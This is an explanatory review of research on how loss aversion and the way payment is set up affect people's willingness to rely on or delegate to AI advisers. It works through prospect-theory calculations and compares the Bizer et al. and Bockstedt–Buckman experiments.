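# Loss aversion and people's willingness to rely on AI for risky choices

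## Trust, reliance and how experiments measure them

Research on reliance on AI studies how people decide whether to act on an AI system's output. For example, a bank customer has $10,000 in savings, and an adviser that the bank describes as an AI recommends moving $6,000 into a share fund, which could gain or lose a lot. The customer can follow the recommendation, ignore it or ask a human banker. The possible loss may affect that choice, since many people show loss aversion, meaning that they give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The choice may also depend on how serious a mistake would be, such as whether the customer would lose spare money or next year's rent.

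The question is much older than current AI. According to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954 and found that formulas beat human judges. In 2000, an analysis of 136 studies found that formulas outperformed them by about 10% on average. Many people still relied on human judgement. Experimenters have since used "algorithm" and "AI" for very different things, including a statistical formula, an average of other people's guesses and, more recently, a working chatbot. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

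*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Hinz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the customer's situation. Customers at a large European savings bank received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. They followed the advice more when a banker had the final say, especially for riskier investments. They may have doubted the AI, liked the banker, or wanted somebody to answer for the result. We need some definitions to distinguish these explanations.

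### Trust, reliance and delegation

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to a person or system because one expects it to perform well. Reliance is acting on a system's output, by following its advice or handing it the decision. Delegation is handing the whole decision to a human or an AI, instead of hearing advice and then deciding.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a person can have one without the other. Suppose the customer thinks poorly of the bank's AI, but the offer closes at midnight, no banker is on duty and the customer knows nothing about funds. The customer may well follow the AI anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Most participants who told Dietvorst and colleagues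 that they had equal confidence in a statistical model and a human forecaster still tied their bonus to the human.

A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 US adults read financial advice in written scenarios and rated its quality, their trust in it and their intention to rely on it. Their impressions of the advice accounted for 75.9% of the variation in trust and 82.9% of the variation in intended reliance. These relationships are strong, but they only link some ratings to others, and nobody in the study had to act on the advice.

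Willingness to take advice is also a poor guide to willingness to delegate. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 adults in the US and UK pre-generated replies to everyday dilemmas from three chatbot advisers, then asked which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants turned down all three in 12% of choices when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and participants were paid by the hour whatever they chose, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between them is large.

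### Three ways to measure reliance

The simplest measure is a choice between a human and an AI. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people in a university laboratory used application data to forecast how well business students had done. A statistical model built from the records of past students made the same forecasts. Each participant then chose whether to earn a bonus from their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast close enough to the truth. This all-or-nothing delegation is easy to interpret, but a participant who barely prefers the model looks identical to one who would never consider anything else. The result also depends on who the human is. Participants appeared more willing to choose the model over another person than over themselves, though that comparison is between separate studies.

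The other common measures need two answers from each participant, one before seeing the advice and one after. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this procedure, the judge-advisor framework, to older research on advice between humans. When the answers are categories, such as "buy" and "don't buy", researchers can calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. If an investor disagrees with the AI about 20 funds out of 50 and switches on 8 of them, the switch fraction is 8/20, or 0.40. Some researchers instead report the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Here it is 38/50, or 0.76, which could be mistaken for heavy reliance, although the investor already agreed with the AI about 30 of the funds before seeing any advice.

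Where the answer is a number, the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the bank customer first plans to put $2,000 into the fund. The AI recommends $6,000, and the customer settles on $3,000. The customer has moved $1,000 out of a possible $4,000:

(3,000 − 2,000) / (6,000 − 2,000) = 0.25

A weight of 0 means that the customer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the customer adopted it completely. Odd cases need a rule. A customer who overshoots to $7,000 has a weight of 1.25, and one who backs away to $1,000 has a weight of −0.25. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reset such values to 1 and 0. If the first answer already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure has no value. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down, which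 would turn the customer's 0.25 into 4.)

Logg and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people tended to move only 30–35% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, people would generally be more accurate if they averaged the two estimates (a weight of 0.5). That benchmark does not apply to advice from an AI that is much better or much worse than the person.

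An average weight can also combine people who respond to advice quite differently. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed South Koreans with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, then showed each of them one of two fixed AI-generated recommendations, either aggressive or conservative. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. But 19% of participants changed nothing. Nearly all of those who revised their portfolios moved towards the advice, and they went about halfway.

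### Right advice, wrong advice

None of these measures shows whether following the AI was a good idea. To judge that, researchers have to know whether the advice was right. This gives four cases, since people can follow or reject advice that is right or wrong.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

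Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Some researchers apply a stricter test. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance only when a person starts with a wrong answer and keeps it despite the AI's good advice. This test leaves out a customer who already wanted a bad fund before the AI recommended it, because the AI didn't cause that mistake.

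In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 unpaid dermatologists between June and September 2023. The doctors classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw what they believed was an AI's verdict, and could then revise their answer. The researchers controlled which verdicts were right. When doctors were wrong at first and the advice was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance, and the advice improved accuracy by only about 1%.

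In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had lay investors choose online between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. A real chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of best choices by over 20 percentage points. One that promoted the worse fund cut that share by almost 30 points, even though participants earned more when they chose well, according to a University of Bayreuth press release (2026). Human advisers had less influence than the chatbot.

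That design avoids a difficulty with most investment advice, which is that a share fund can be the better bet and still lose money. For risky choices, "right" has to mean the better option given what was knowable at the time, whether or not it paid off.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. A person with calibrated trust expects a lot from an AI that is nearly always right on that task, and little from one that is often wrong. How often people use a system doesn't show whether their trust is calibrated. Irlenbusch (2026) argues in *Human Trust in AI* that researchers have to compare people's behaviour with the evidence about the system's performance.

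The comparison can be tricky even when all four cases are known. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. With a plain display, participants followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With a richer display, which added explanations and separate advice for each kind of input, those figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The share of all trials that participants handled correctly rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because they followed the AI more often and most of its advice was right. If the AI had been right on only half of the trials, the same rates would have produced overall shares of 55.8% with the plain display and 56.4% with the richer one, which is practically no difference.

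A participant who followed every piece of advice would have scored 75%, better than the average under either display. That participant would over-rely whenever the AI was wrong, but someone who couldn't spot the AI's errors could hardly do better. A count of over-reliance alone therefore doesn't show that trust is too high, and how much caution is justified depends on what else the person knows.

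### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The two main terms in discussions of this subject are algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgement to an algorithm known to have performed better. Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 after finding that people were less likely to bet on a statistical model once they had seen it make forecasts, including errors, even though it beat the human forecasters. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference. Logg and colleagues coined the term in 2019 after finding that people relied more on the same advice when it was attributed to an algorithm rather than to other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, with a prize draw for accuracy, and gave the advice a weighting of 0.45 when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when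 it was labelled as other people's estimates.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. The studies also used different measures. Self-confidence affects whether people choose their own forecast over a model's, but its effect is largely removed when researchers compare how much weight people give the same advice labelled as coming from a person or an algorithm. When Logg and colleagues made participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, algorithm appreciation weakened.

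Irlenbusch, who surveyed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, concludes that neither label describes people in general. In some experiments, people kept control of decisions that an algorithm would have made better. In others, they followed poor advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human. The survey is selective and calculates no average effect, so it can't show which mistake is more common. Still, the mixed results suggest that people have no fixed attitude towards machines, so it is more useful to ask which features of a decision lead them to rely on algorithms too little or too much.

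### Why real payment matters

People lose no money by saying they would trust an AI with $6,000. Participants paid a flat fee also lose no money if they reject good advice, or accept bad advice to finish the task faster. Tying pay to the decision gives them a reason to think about whether the advice is good, but many studies don't do this. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of human-AI decisions with online workers. Of the 88 papers that described the components of pay, 41 mentioned only a base payment.

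Paying participants can change how much they rely on an algorithm. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) had almost 1,500 participants estimate prices with help from an AI algorithm. Those whose pay depended on performance spent longer on the task and relied more on the algorithm than those on a fixed wage. In an earlier abstract, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner and colleagues note that experiments from 1986 and 1990 had pointed the other way, with payment seeming to lead people to put in unproductive effort of their own instead of relying on the algorithm. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that hypothetical answers err in a known direction and correct for it.

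Reliance depends on how people are paid as well as whether they are paid. In a second study with 206 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how accurate a forecast had to be to earn the bonus. Participants with the easiest target were the least likely to choose the model, although the difference from one of the two stricter rules was borderline. The easy target had made them more confident in their own forecasts but had barely changed their confidence in the model.

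Bonuses are also limited as a way to study losses. The laboratory participants in these 2015 studies received $10 for turning up and could earn up to $10 more, so at worst they missed out on extra money. The bank customer can end up with less than the original $10,000. An experiment reproduces that situation only if participants can lose money they already regard as theirs.

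## Loss aversion and what it predicts about using AI

Whether people regard money as already theirs matters because they tend to judge an outcome by how much they gain or lose relative to a starting state, which economists call the reference point. Suppose the bank customer's $6,000 in the share fund grows to $7,000 and then falls to $6,500. A customer who still has the original $6,000 in mind sees a gain of $500, while one who had got used to having $7,000 sees a loss of $500.

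In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) used this idea as the basis for a theory of how people choose between risky options. The theory assumes that people care about gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than about their final wealth as in older models, so moving the reference point can change a decision. The theory doesn't specify what that point is. Experimenters usually take it to be whatever a participant had before the choice, but someone who has just received €3 at the laboratory may still think of it as the experimenter's money.

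### The value function and probability weighting

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory the form that most researchers now use. A value function converts each gain or loss, x, into a number for how much it matters to the person:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

The exponent α sets how quickly additional money loses its impact. If α is 1, a gain of €200 matters exactly twice as much as a gain of €100. Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88, which makes €200 matter about 1.84 times as much. The multiplier λ, called the loss-aversion coefficient, is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain. They estimated it at 2.25. With these figures, winning €3 has a value of 3^0.88 = 2.63, and losing €3 has a value of −2.25 × 2.63 = −5.92. A λ of 1 means no loss aversion. Researchers call people with a λ below 1 loss tolerant, because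 they give gains more weight than losses.

The simplest way to value a risky option is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. But people often choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Tversky and Kahneman therefore replaced each probability, p, with a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses this formula to simulate people playing games against AI agents that use probabilities unchanged. It keeps the 1992 estimates of γ, which are 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 70% chance of a gain then counts as 0.53, and a 1% chance of a loss counts as 0.04, which is one reason a rare disaster can dominate a decision. The weights describe how people choose rather than what they believe, so someone may know that an AI succeeds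 70% of the time and still choose as if the figure were lower.

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates of these curves from 166 papers and found the same broad pattern. The estimates also depended on how experimenters asked the questions, which shouldn't happen if the curves describe stable preferences. In one experiment they cite, the economist Ryan Oprea removed the risk from the choices but kept them equally complicated, and people still responded too weakly to the stated percentages. The weights may therefore partly reflect how hard the calculations are.

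### A 70% AI against a 60% human

In an experiment on how people choose between a human and an AI, the AI had a 70% chance of succeeding at a task and the human had a 60% chance. Suppose €3 is at stake. In the gain frame, a person starts with nothing and receives €3 if the chosen helper succeeds. In the loss frame, the person starts with €3 and loses it if the helper fails. In both frames, the person ends up with €3 if the helper succeeds and nothing if it fails.

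With unweighted probabilities and the 1992 estimates, the AI's advantage over the human is:

gain frame: (0.70 − 0.60) × 2.63 = 0.26

loss frame: (0.40 − 0.30) × 5.92 = 0.59

Choosing the AI cuts the chance of failure by 10 percentage points in both frames. Those 10 points are worth 2.25 times as much in the loss frame because a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Loss aversion alone therefore predicts a stronger preference for the AI in the loss frame.

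Probability weighting doesn't change this conclusion. It changes the chances of success in the gain frame from 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.53 and 0.47, and the chances of failure in the loss frame from 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.33 and 0.39. The AI's advantage falls to 0.16 in the gain frame and 0.38 in the loss frame, so it is still more than twice as large in the loss frame. No positive values of α and λ make the human the better choice, because the AI offers a better chance of the same good result.

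A wider gap only affects behaviour if people sometimes choose the worse option. Someone who always picked the option with the higher value would choose the AI in both frames. Researchers usually assume that people make mistakes, and that they make fewer when the difference is large. One common formula for this is:

probability of choosing the AI = 1 / (1 + e^(−advantage))

With unweighted probabilities, this gives 57% in the gain frame and 64% in the loss frame. The exact percentages are only illustrative because they also depend on how sensitive people are to differences in value.

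*Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers can only identify loss aversion from mixed gambles, in which a person could either gain or lose. When every possible outcome is zero or a loss, as in this example's loss frame, λ multiplies both options equally and cancels out of the comparison. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which fits the same function to choices by language models, adds that the fitted λ then partly reflects how consistently the choices follow value. If people chose the AI more often in the loss frame, they could be loss averse, but they could equally have a λ of 1 and be taking more care.

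A move towards the human would fit neither explanation. People might doubt that the AI succeeds 70% of the time, or prefer to have a person to blame. They might also be responding to something the example leaves out, such as an AI whose rare failures do far more harm than a human's.

Loss aversion can still make people turn down an AI if they can refuse the risk altogether. Suppose success now wins €3, failure costs people €3 of their own money, and they can walk away with nothing won or lost. With unweighted probabilities, the gamble is worthwhile with the human's help only if λ is below 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and with the AI's help only if λ is below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. Someone with a λ of 2 would therefore accept the gamble with the AI's help but not the human's, while someone with a λ of 3 would refuse it with either.

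This resembles the bank customer's choice more closely, since the customer can leave the $6,000 in savings. A loss-averse customer may reject the AI's recommendation even while believing that the AI forecasts very well, and would reject the same recommendation from a banker. An experimenter who offers only "follow the AI" or "keep your savings" could easily mistake this refusal for distrust of AI. To separate loss aversion from distrust, the experiment needs a condition where a human recommends the same fund.

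### Other reactions to possible losses

People also use "loss aversion" loosely to mean any caution about risk. Risk aversion is a preference for a certain outcome over a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff, and it can occur when nobody stands to lose anything. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) found both risk aversion and loss tolerance in a paid survey of 1,000 people representative of the US population. Only 39% preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a certain $5.90, although the gamble paid $7.50 on average. But 60% accepted a coin toss to win $10 or lose $12 when they could have chosen $0. So someone who isn't loss averse may still want an AI to recommend safe investments.

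The reflection effect is the tendency to avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses. Suppose the customer can sell the fund now and lose $500, or hold it with equal chances of losing $1,000 and losing nothing. With the 1992 value function and unweighted probabilities, the certain loss has a value of −534 and the gamble −491, so the customer gambles. The customer would make the same choice with a λ of 1, since the effect comes from α, which makes the second $500 hurt less than the first. If an AI recommends holding and the customer agrees, the customer may have preferred the gamble anyway. In a loss frame, researchers therefore have to check whether the AI is the riskier option before they attribute a preference for it to trust.

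Loss aversion also differs from simply disliking losses, so careful behaviour when facing a loss is weak evidence about λ. Someone with a λ of 1 dislikes losing €3 as much as they enjoy winning it, and still has good reason to choose the more reliable helper. *Loss avoidance during social interactions* separates this general avoidance from loss aversion in three laboratory experiments, with 24, 46 and 44 participants. Pairs of participants played repeated games in which they could cooperate or not, and their decisions added to or reduced their pay. The results contained weak evidence that players avoided losses and no evidence that they were loss averse.

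In 2013, the psychologists Eldad Yechiam and Guy Hochman proposed loss attention, the idea that possible losses make people concentrate on a decision but don't necessarily make them give the losses extra weight. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) reports that in Yechiam and Hochman's experiments, adding losses to a gamble could make people choose it more often over a safer option that paid less on average. Loss aversion predicts the opposite, because adding a loss should make the gamble less attractive.

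In the 70% against 60% example, loss attention and loss aversion both favour the AI when a loss is possible. They predict different choices when the AI's recommendation has the higher average payoff but could lose money, while a human recommends something safe. Loss aversion then pushes people towards the human's recommendation, while loss attention pushes them towards the AI's if concentrating helps them notice that it pays more on average. But extra attention can't explain every case. Ert and Erev also describe an experiment in which adding a possible loss of 5 cents made a gamble more popular even though the safer option paid more on average.

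### How general is loss aversion?

The famous estimate of loss aversion, 2.25, is the median for 25 graduate students, whose pay didn't depend on their choices. Collins recounts in *Kahneman and Tversky's “debatable” loss aversion assumption* that Yechiam has pointed out that the earlier 1979 article argued for loss aversion without reporting any experiments on it.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), by Brown and colleagues, combines 607 estimates from 150 articles. Its mean λ is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The median of the raw estimates in the working paper was only 1.69, because some very high values pull the mean upwards. A 2018 meta-analysis by Walasek and colleagues refitted one model to the original data from 17 articles on mixed gambles and estimated λ at 1.31. An average near 2 therefore fairly describes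 the published estimates, but it depends a lot on which studies and methods researchers include.

Ert and Erev argue that loss aversion appears under particular conditions. They ran experiments in which students made choices for real money, in Israeli sheqels (about $0.27 each) or agoras (100 to the sheqel). Most choices involved gambles with equal chances of a good and a bad outcome. The table gives the share of choices in which students took the riskier option.

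| Condition that encourages loss aversion | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the gamble means keeping the status quo | 32% agreed to "play" for ±1,000 agoras | 49% chose the same gamble over 0 |
| The safe option makes a gain more likely | 38% risked a loss instead of taking a certain gain | 54% took an equal risk when every outcome was a gain |
| The payoffs are large numbers | 32% agreed to play for ±1,000 agoras | 53% agreed to play for ±10 sheqels, the same amount |
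| The stakes are high | 22% chose ±100 sheqels over 0 | 48% chose ±10 sheqels over 0 |
| Most of the other gambles on offer are better | 34% took the larger gamble | 62% took it when it was in the middle of the range |
| A long series of choices has no feedback and is hard to calculate | 41% over 90 choices with similar average payoffs | 50% when some average payoffs clearly differed |

Some of these differences are small or borderline, and the samples were modest (46 students in the high-stakes experiment, for example). Still, the first row matters for research on AI. Refusal is the status quo when people are asked "Would you follow the AI's recommendation?" but not when they are asked "Would you choose the AI or the human?", so the same person could look more loss averse in response to the first question.

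Mrkva and colleagues (2020) defended loss aversion at small stakes, reporting it in a very large sample even for losses of €2 to €7. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, suspected that the questions produced this result. Participants had seen a list of gambles in which the gain was fixed and the loss increased, and most of the losses were smaller than the gain. On one such list, someone answering at random would appear to have an average loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of about 3.5.

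Zeif and Yechiam first repeated the original task online, with participants who received a flat $1 and made hypothetical choices. Only 22.8% accepted an even chance of winning or losing 6, much as Mrkva and colleagues had found. They then placed the losses evenly above and below the gain and showed the gambles in random order. With these changes, 50.7% accepted the even gamble, and the average λ was 0.92. Across five experiments with 2,001 participants, Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts, a λ of 1.16 for average losses of $40, and a λ of 1.54 at $100. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome for the 2020 study as "mixed".

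Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) gave a more theoretical reply in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*. They point out that a person can be indifferent to a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing the same amount and still be loss averse. If a 50% chance of a gain counts as 0.5 but a 50% chance of a loss counts as only 0.4, indifference implies a λ of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. They therefore measured value and probability weighting separately in 266 Dutch students, using gains of €10 for one group and €2,000 for another. Estimates of λ ranged from 1.25 to 1.45, and the size of the stakes made little difference.

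This shows that accepting a small even gamble doesn't prove that someone has a λ of 1, but it doesn't show that Ert and Erev's results come from probability weighting. With the 1992 weights, the correction goes slightly the other way, and indifference implies a λ of about 0.93. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's participants also made only hypothetical choices, whereas Ert and Erev's students could lose real money. Even if the reply is right, it supports a λ well below the traditional 2.25.

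Loss aversion is also harder to identify when the stakes are high. Losing $1,000 that would have paid the rent can do more harm than an extra $1,000 does good, so people may sensibly refuse an even gamble of that size without any special sensitivity to losses. Much of the dispute therefore concerns small amounts, for which ordinary concern about wealth can't explain much caution. In high-stakes experiments, researchers can also confuse loss aversion with gravity, which is how serious the consequences of a wrong decision feel.

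The recent evidence on who is loss averse may be the most awkward for the traditional view. Across their three paid US surveys, with 3,000 people in total, Chapman and colleagues classified 57%, 47% and 55% as loss tolerant. The same method gave only 32%, 22% and 16% in comparisons with students. Economists whom they asked to predict how many members of the public would accept the $10 or $12 coin toss guessed 30% on average, half the true figure. People with higher cognitive ability were more often loss averse, so inattentive or confused answers are an obvious suspect, but the pattern survived when the researchers removed the least attentive participants. Loss-tolerant people also reported more gambling and kept more of their assets in shares, which suggests that the measure picks up something real. (Language models vary too: in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), some reasoning models had a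 λ of about 1.)

This dispute affects the size of the AI's predicted advantage over the human, but the AI keeps an advantage at every value of λ considered here. If α stays at 0.88, the AI's unweighted advantage in the loss frame is 0.51 with a λ of 1.955 and 0.34 with a λ of 1.31. At a λ of 1, which critics would expect for a sum as small as €3, it is 0.26, the same as in the gain frame. For a loss-tolerant person with a λ of 0.5, it would be only 0.13. That person might choose the AI less reliably under threat of a loss, but would still have no reason to prefer the human.

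## Choosing between a human and an AI when money can be lost

In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) had students choose between an AI with a 70% chance of success and a human with a 60% chance. The students chose the AI less often when they could lose money than when they could win it, which is the opposite of what loss aversion predicts. Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, found a shift towards AI, with the threat of a loss removing a preference for human help. Bizer and colleagues advise anyone promoting AI to stress what people could gain from it, while Bockstedt and Buckman present loss framing as a simple way to reduce algorithm aversion.

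### An investment with €3 at stake

Bizer and colleagues tested 200 students at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Wolfsburg, Germany, between 24 April and 8 May 2024. The students were 22 years old on average, and two thirds studied business. They all began with a tedious task, translating 50 combinations of letters into numbers using a table that changed every round. The researchers wanted the students to feel they had earned their money, because people often gamble more freely with money they have just been given.

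In the loss frame, 100 students earned €5 for this job, and a supervisor handed each of them a banknote. They then had to choose either a "capital market expert" with a 40% chance of failure or a "robo-advisor" with a 30% chance of failure to make an investment for them. The instructions described the robo-advisor as a specialised computer program that analyses the markets and invests on the customer's behalf. If the investment failed, the student lost €3. In the gain frame, the other 100 students earned €2 and could win another €3. Their instructions presented the same odds as chances of success, 60% for the expert and 70% for the robo-advisor.

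Every student therefore finished with either €2 or €5. In both frames, the average payoff was €4.10 with the robo-advisor and €3.80 with the expert.

A computer drew the result at random using the stated odds, and no AI or expert invested anything. The instructions told students that a random draw would determine their pay. A student who believed this was choosing between two lotteries, the better of which was labeled as a robo-advisor, so doubts about whether computers can predict share prices shouldn't have mattered.

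In the gain frame, 91 of the 100 students chose the robo-advisor, compared with 77 in the loss frame. If the frame made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about 0.7% of such experiments (p = 0.007). The researchers had predicted that the loss frame would make the robo-advisor more popular.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The standard error of the difference is:

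√(0.91 × 0.09/100 + 0.77 × 0.23/100) = 0.051

The 95% confidence interval is then 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.051, or 4 to 24 percentage points. A 4-point effect would hardly matter in practice, but a 24-point effect would deter nearly a quarter of people from choosing the better option. Even in the loss frame, students preferred the robo-advisor by more than three to one.

Bizer and colleagues conclude that loss aversion seems to have made algorithm aversion worse, but the standard model of loss aversion can't produce their result. In the gain frame, 91% of students chose the robo-advisor, compared with 77% in the loss frame. If we set the students' sensitivity to differences in value so that the model matches the 91%, it predicts that over 99% will choose the robo-advisor in the loss frame, assuming unweighted probabilities and a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25. To match the 77%, λ would have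 to be about 0.52, meaning that the students were loss tolerant and gave losses less weight than gains.

Bizer and colleagues suggest that losing hard-earned money feels more serious than failing to win extra, and that people turn to humans for serious decisions. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues tested for that second pattern in the same laboratory during the same two weeks (*Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, 2026). The explanation may be right, but Bizer and colleagues proposed it after seeing a result they hadn't expected, and they didn't ask students how serious the choice felt. With €3 at stake, it may not have felt very serious in either frame.

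### When poor performance costs money

In several studies by Bockstedt and Buckman, people could delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When participants earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred human assistance, even when the researchers had shown that the AI did the task better. When participants started with a sum of money and lost some of it for poor performance, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. This pattern held across different levels of task complexity and payment sizes.

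The programme of the *32nd Workshop on Information Technologies and Systems* (2022) lists an early presentation of this research in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. *Management Science* accepted the paper in March 2025, according to Bockstedt's CV (2025). At least the earliest participants therefore had little experience of current AI, and their preference for human help may not be typical of people who now use AI every day.

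The rates of delegation to humans and to AI could have become similar in several ways. Suppose that, in the gain frame, 60% of people delegate to a human assistant and 40% delegate to an AI. Each row of the table shows one way this gap could close. These percentages and the figures in the table are invented.

| Delegation to the human in the loss frame | Delegation to the AI in the loss frame | What the threat of a loss did |
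|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | It made people more willing to use the AI |
| 40% | 40% | It put people off the human and left use of the AI unchanged |
| 50% | 50% | It moved both rates by the same amount |
| 75% | 75% | It made people more willing to delegate to anyone, but especially to the AI |

A company that wanted its staff to use a good AI tool would be pleased with the result in the first row. In the second, the company's penalties would not have increased use of the tool, and its staff would have stopped accepting help from one another. According to the abstract of *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, the preference for human assistance disappeared, but the abstract doesn't include the delegation rates needed to tell which row describes what happened. The paper's data files should make it possible to find out without a new experiment.

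Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) give some reason to doubt that people automatically hand over more decisions when they could lose money. In two small experiments, with 26 and 25 participants, people chose between shapes to win money in some trials and to avoid losing it in others. They could also delegate the choice to an adviser whose average payoff they knew. Participants kept too many decisions for themselves, even when a mistake would cost them money and even though they weren't overestimating their own accuracy. Neither experiment compared a human adviser with an AI, so the study can't explain Bockstedt and Buckman's result, but it is a reason to take the second row of the table more seriously.

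Similar delegation rates also don't show that people relied on the AI when they should have. If participants had to choose between a human and a better AI, they should have picked the AI every time, so an even split would mean they relied on it far too little. If each participant instead chose between one assistant and doing the task alone, similar rates could be ideal, provided that both assistants were better than the participant.

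### Situational awareness as the cause

Bockstedt and Buckman report evidence that the loss frame worked by increasing participants' situational awareness, a concept best known from research on pilots and air traffic controllers. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* cites the work of the engineer Mica Endsley, who describes situational awareness as noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In a delegation task, that could mean noticing that the AI has made fewer mistakes than the human, realising that those mistakes would cost money, and expecting the AI to do better on the next task too.

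This resembles loss attention, so it could explain the result without any loss aversion, despite the paper's title.

It is hard to show that awareness is the cause. If researchers measured awareness after introducing the loss frame, it might correlate with willingness to use the AI only because people who already know a lot about AI follow the task more closely and like the AI more, whatever the frame. A stronger test would raise awareness without threatening anyone with a loss, for example by making participants write down each assistant's score before they choose. If awareness is the cause, this should also shrink the preference for the human when participants can only gain.

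The explanation also seems incomplete if participants were choosing directly between the two assistants. Someone who fully understood that the AI was better should have preferred it rather than being indifferent. Greater awareness may have offset a preference for human help without eliminating it, or it may have affected only some participants.

### Where the two results disagree

The table compares the main features of the experiments.

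| | Bizer and colleagues | Bockstedt and Buckman |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Pick an expert or a robo-advisor to make an investment | Delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant |
| Evidence that the AI is better | The instructions state the odds | The researchers show that it performs better |
| Money at risk | €3 out of €5 earned in a coding task | Part of an initial endowment |
| Tests | One experiment with one choice per student | Several studies with different tasks and payments |
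| Gain frame | 91% choose the AI | Strong preference for the human |
| Loss frame | 77% choose the AI | Similar rates for the human and the AI |

The experiments differ most in the gain frame, where nobody can lose anything. Bizer and colleagues' students were ten times as likely to choose the AI as the human, while Bockstedt and Buckman's participants strongly preferred the human. Under the threat of a loss, both groups moved towards treating the two alike. Much of the conflict is therefore about why the groups' preferences were so different when no loss was possible.

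Perhaps the threat of a loss simply weakens whatever preference people already have. They might become flustered, for instance, and choose more randomly. This could explain the Wolfsburg result. If about a third of the students in the loss frame had picked at random and the rest had chosen as students did in the gain frame, 77% would have picked the robo-advisor, which matches the actual share. But it is a poor explanation of both results together, because random choice would have to be far more common to turn a strong preference into none at all, and it is the opposite of the greater awareness that Bockstedt and Buckman report.

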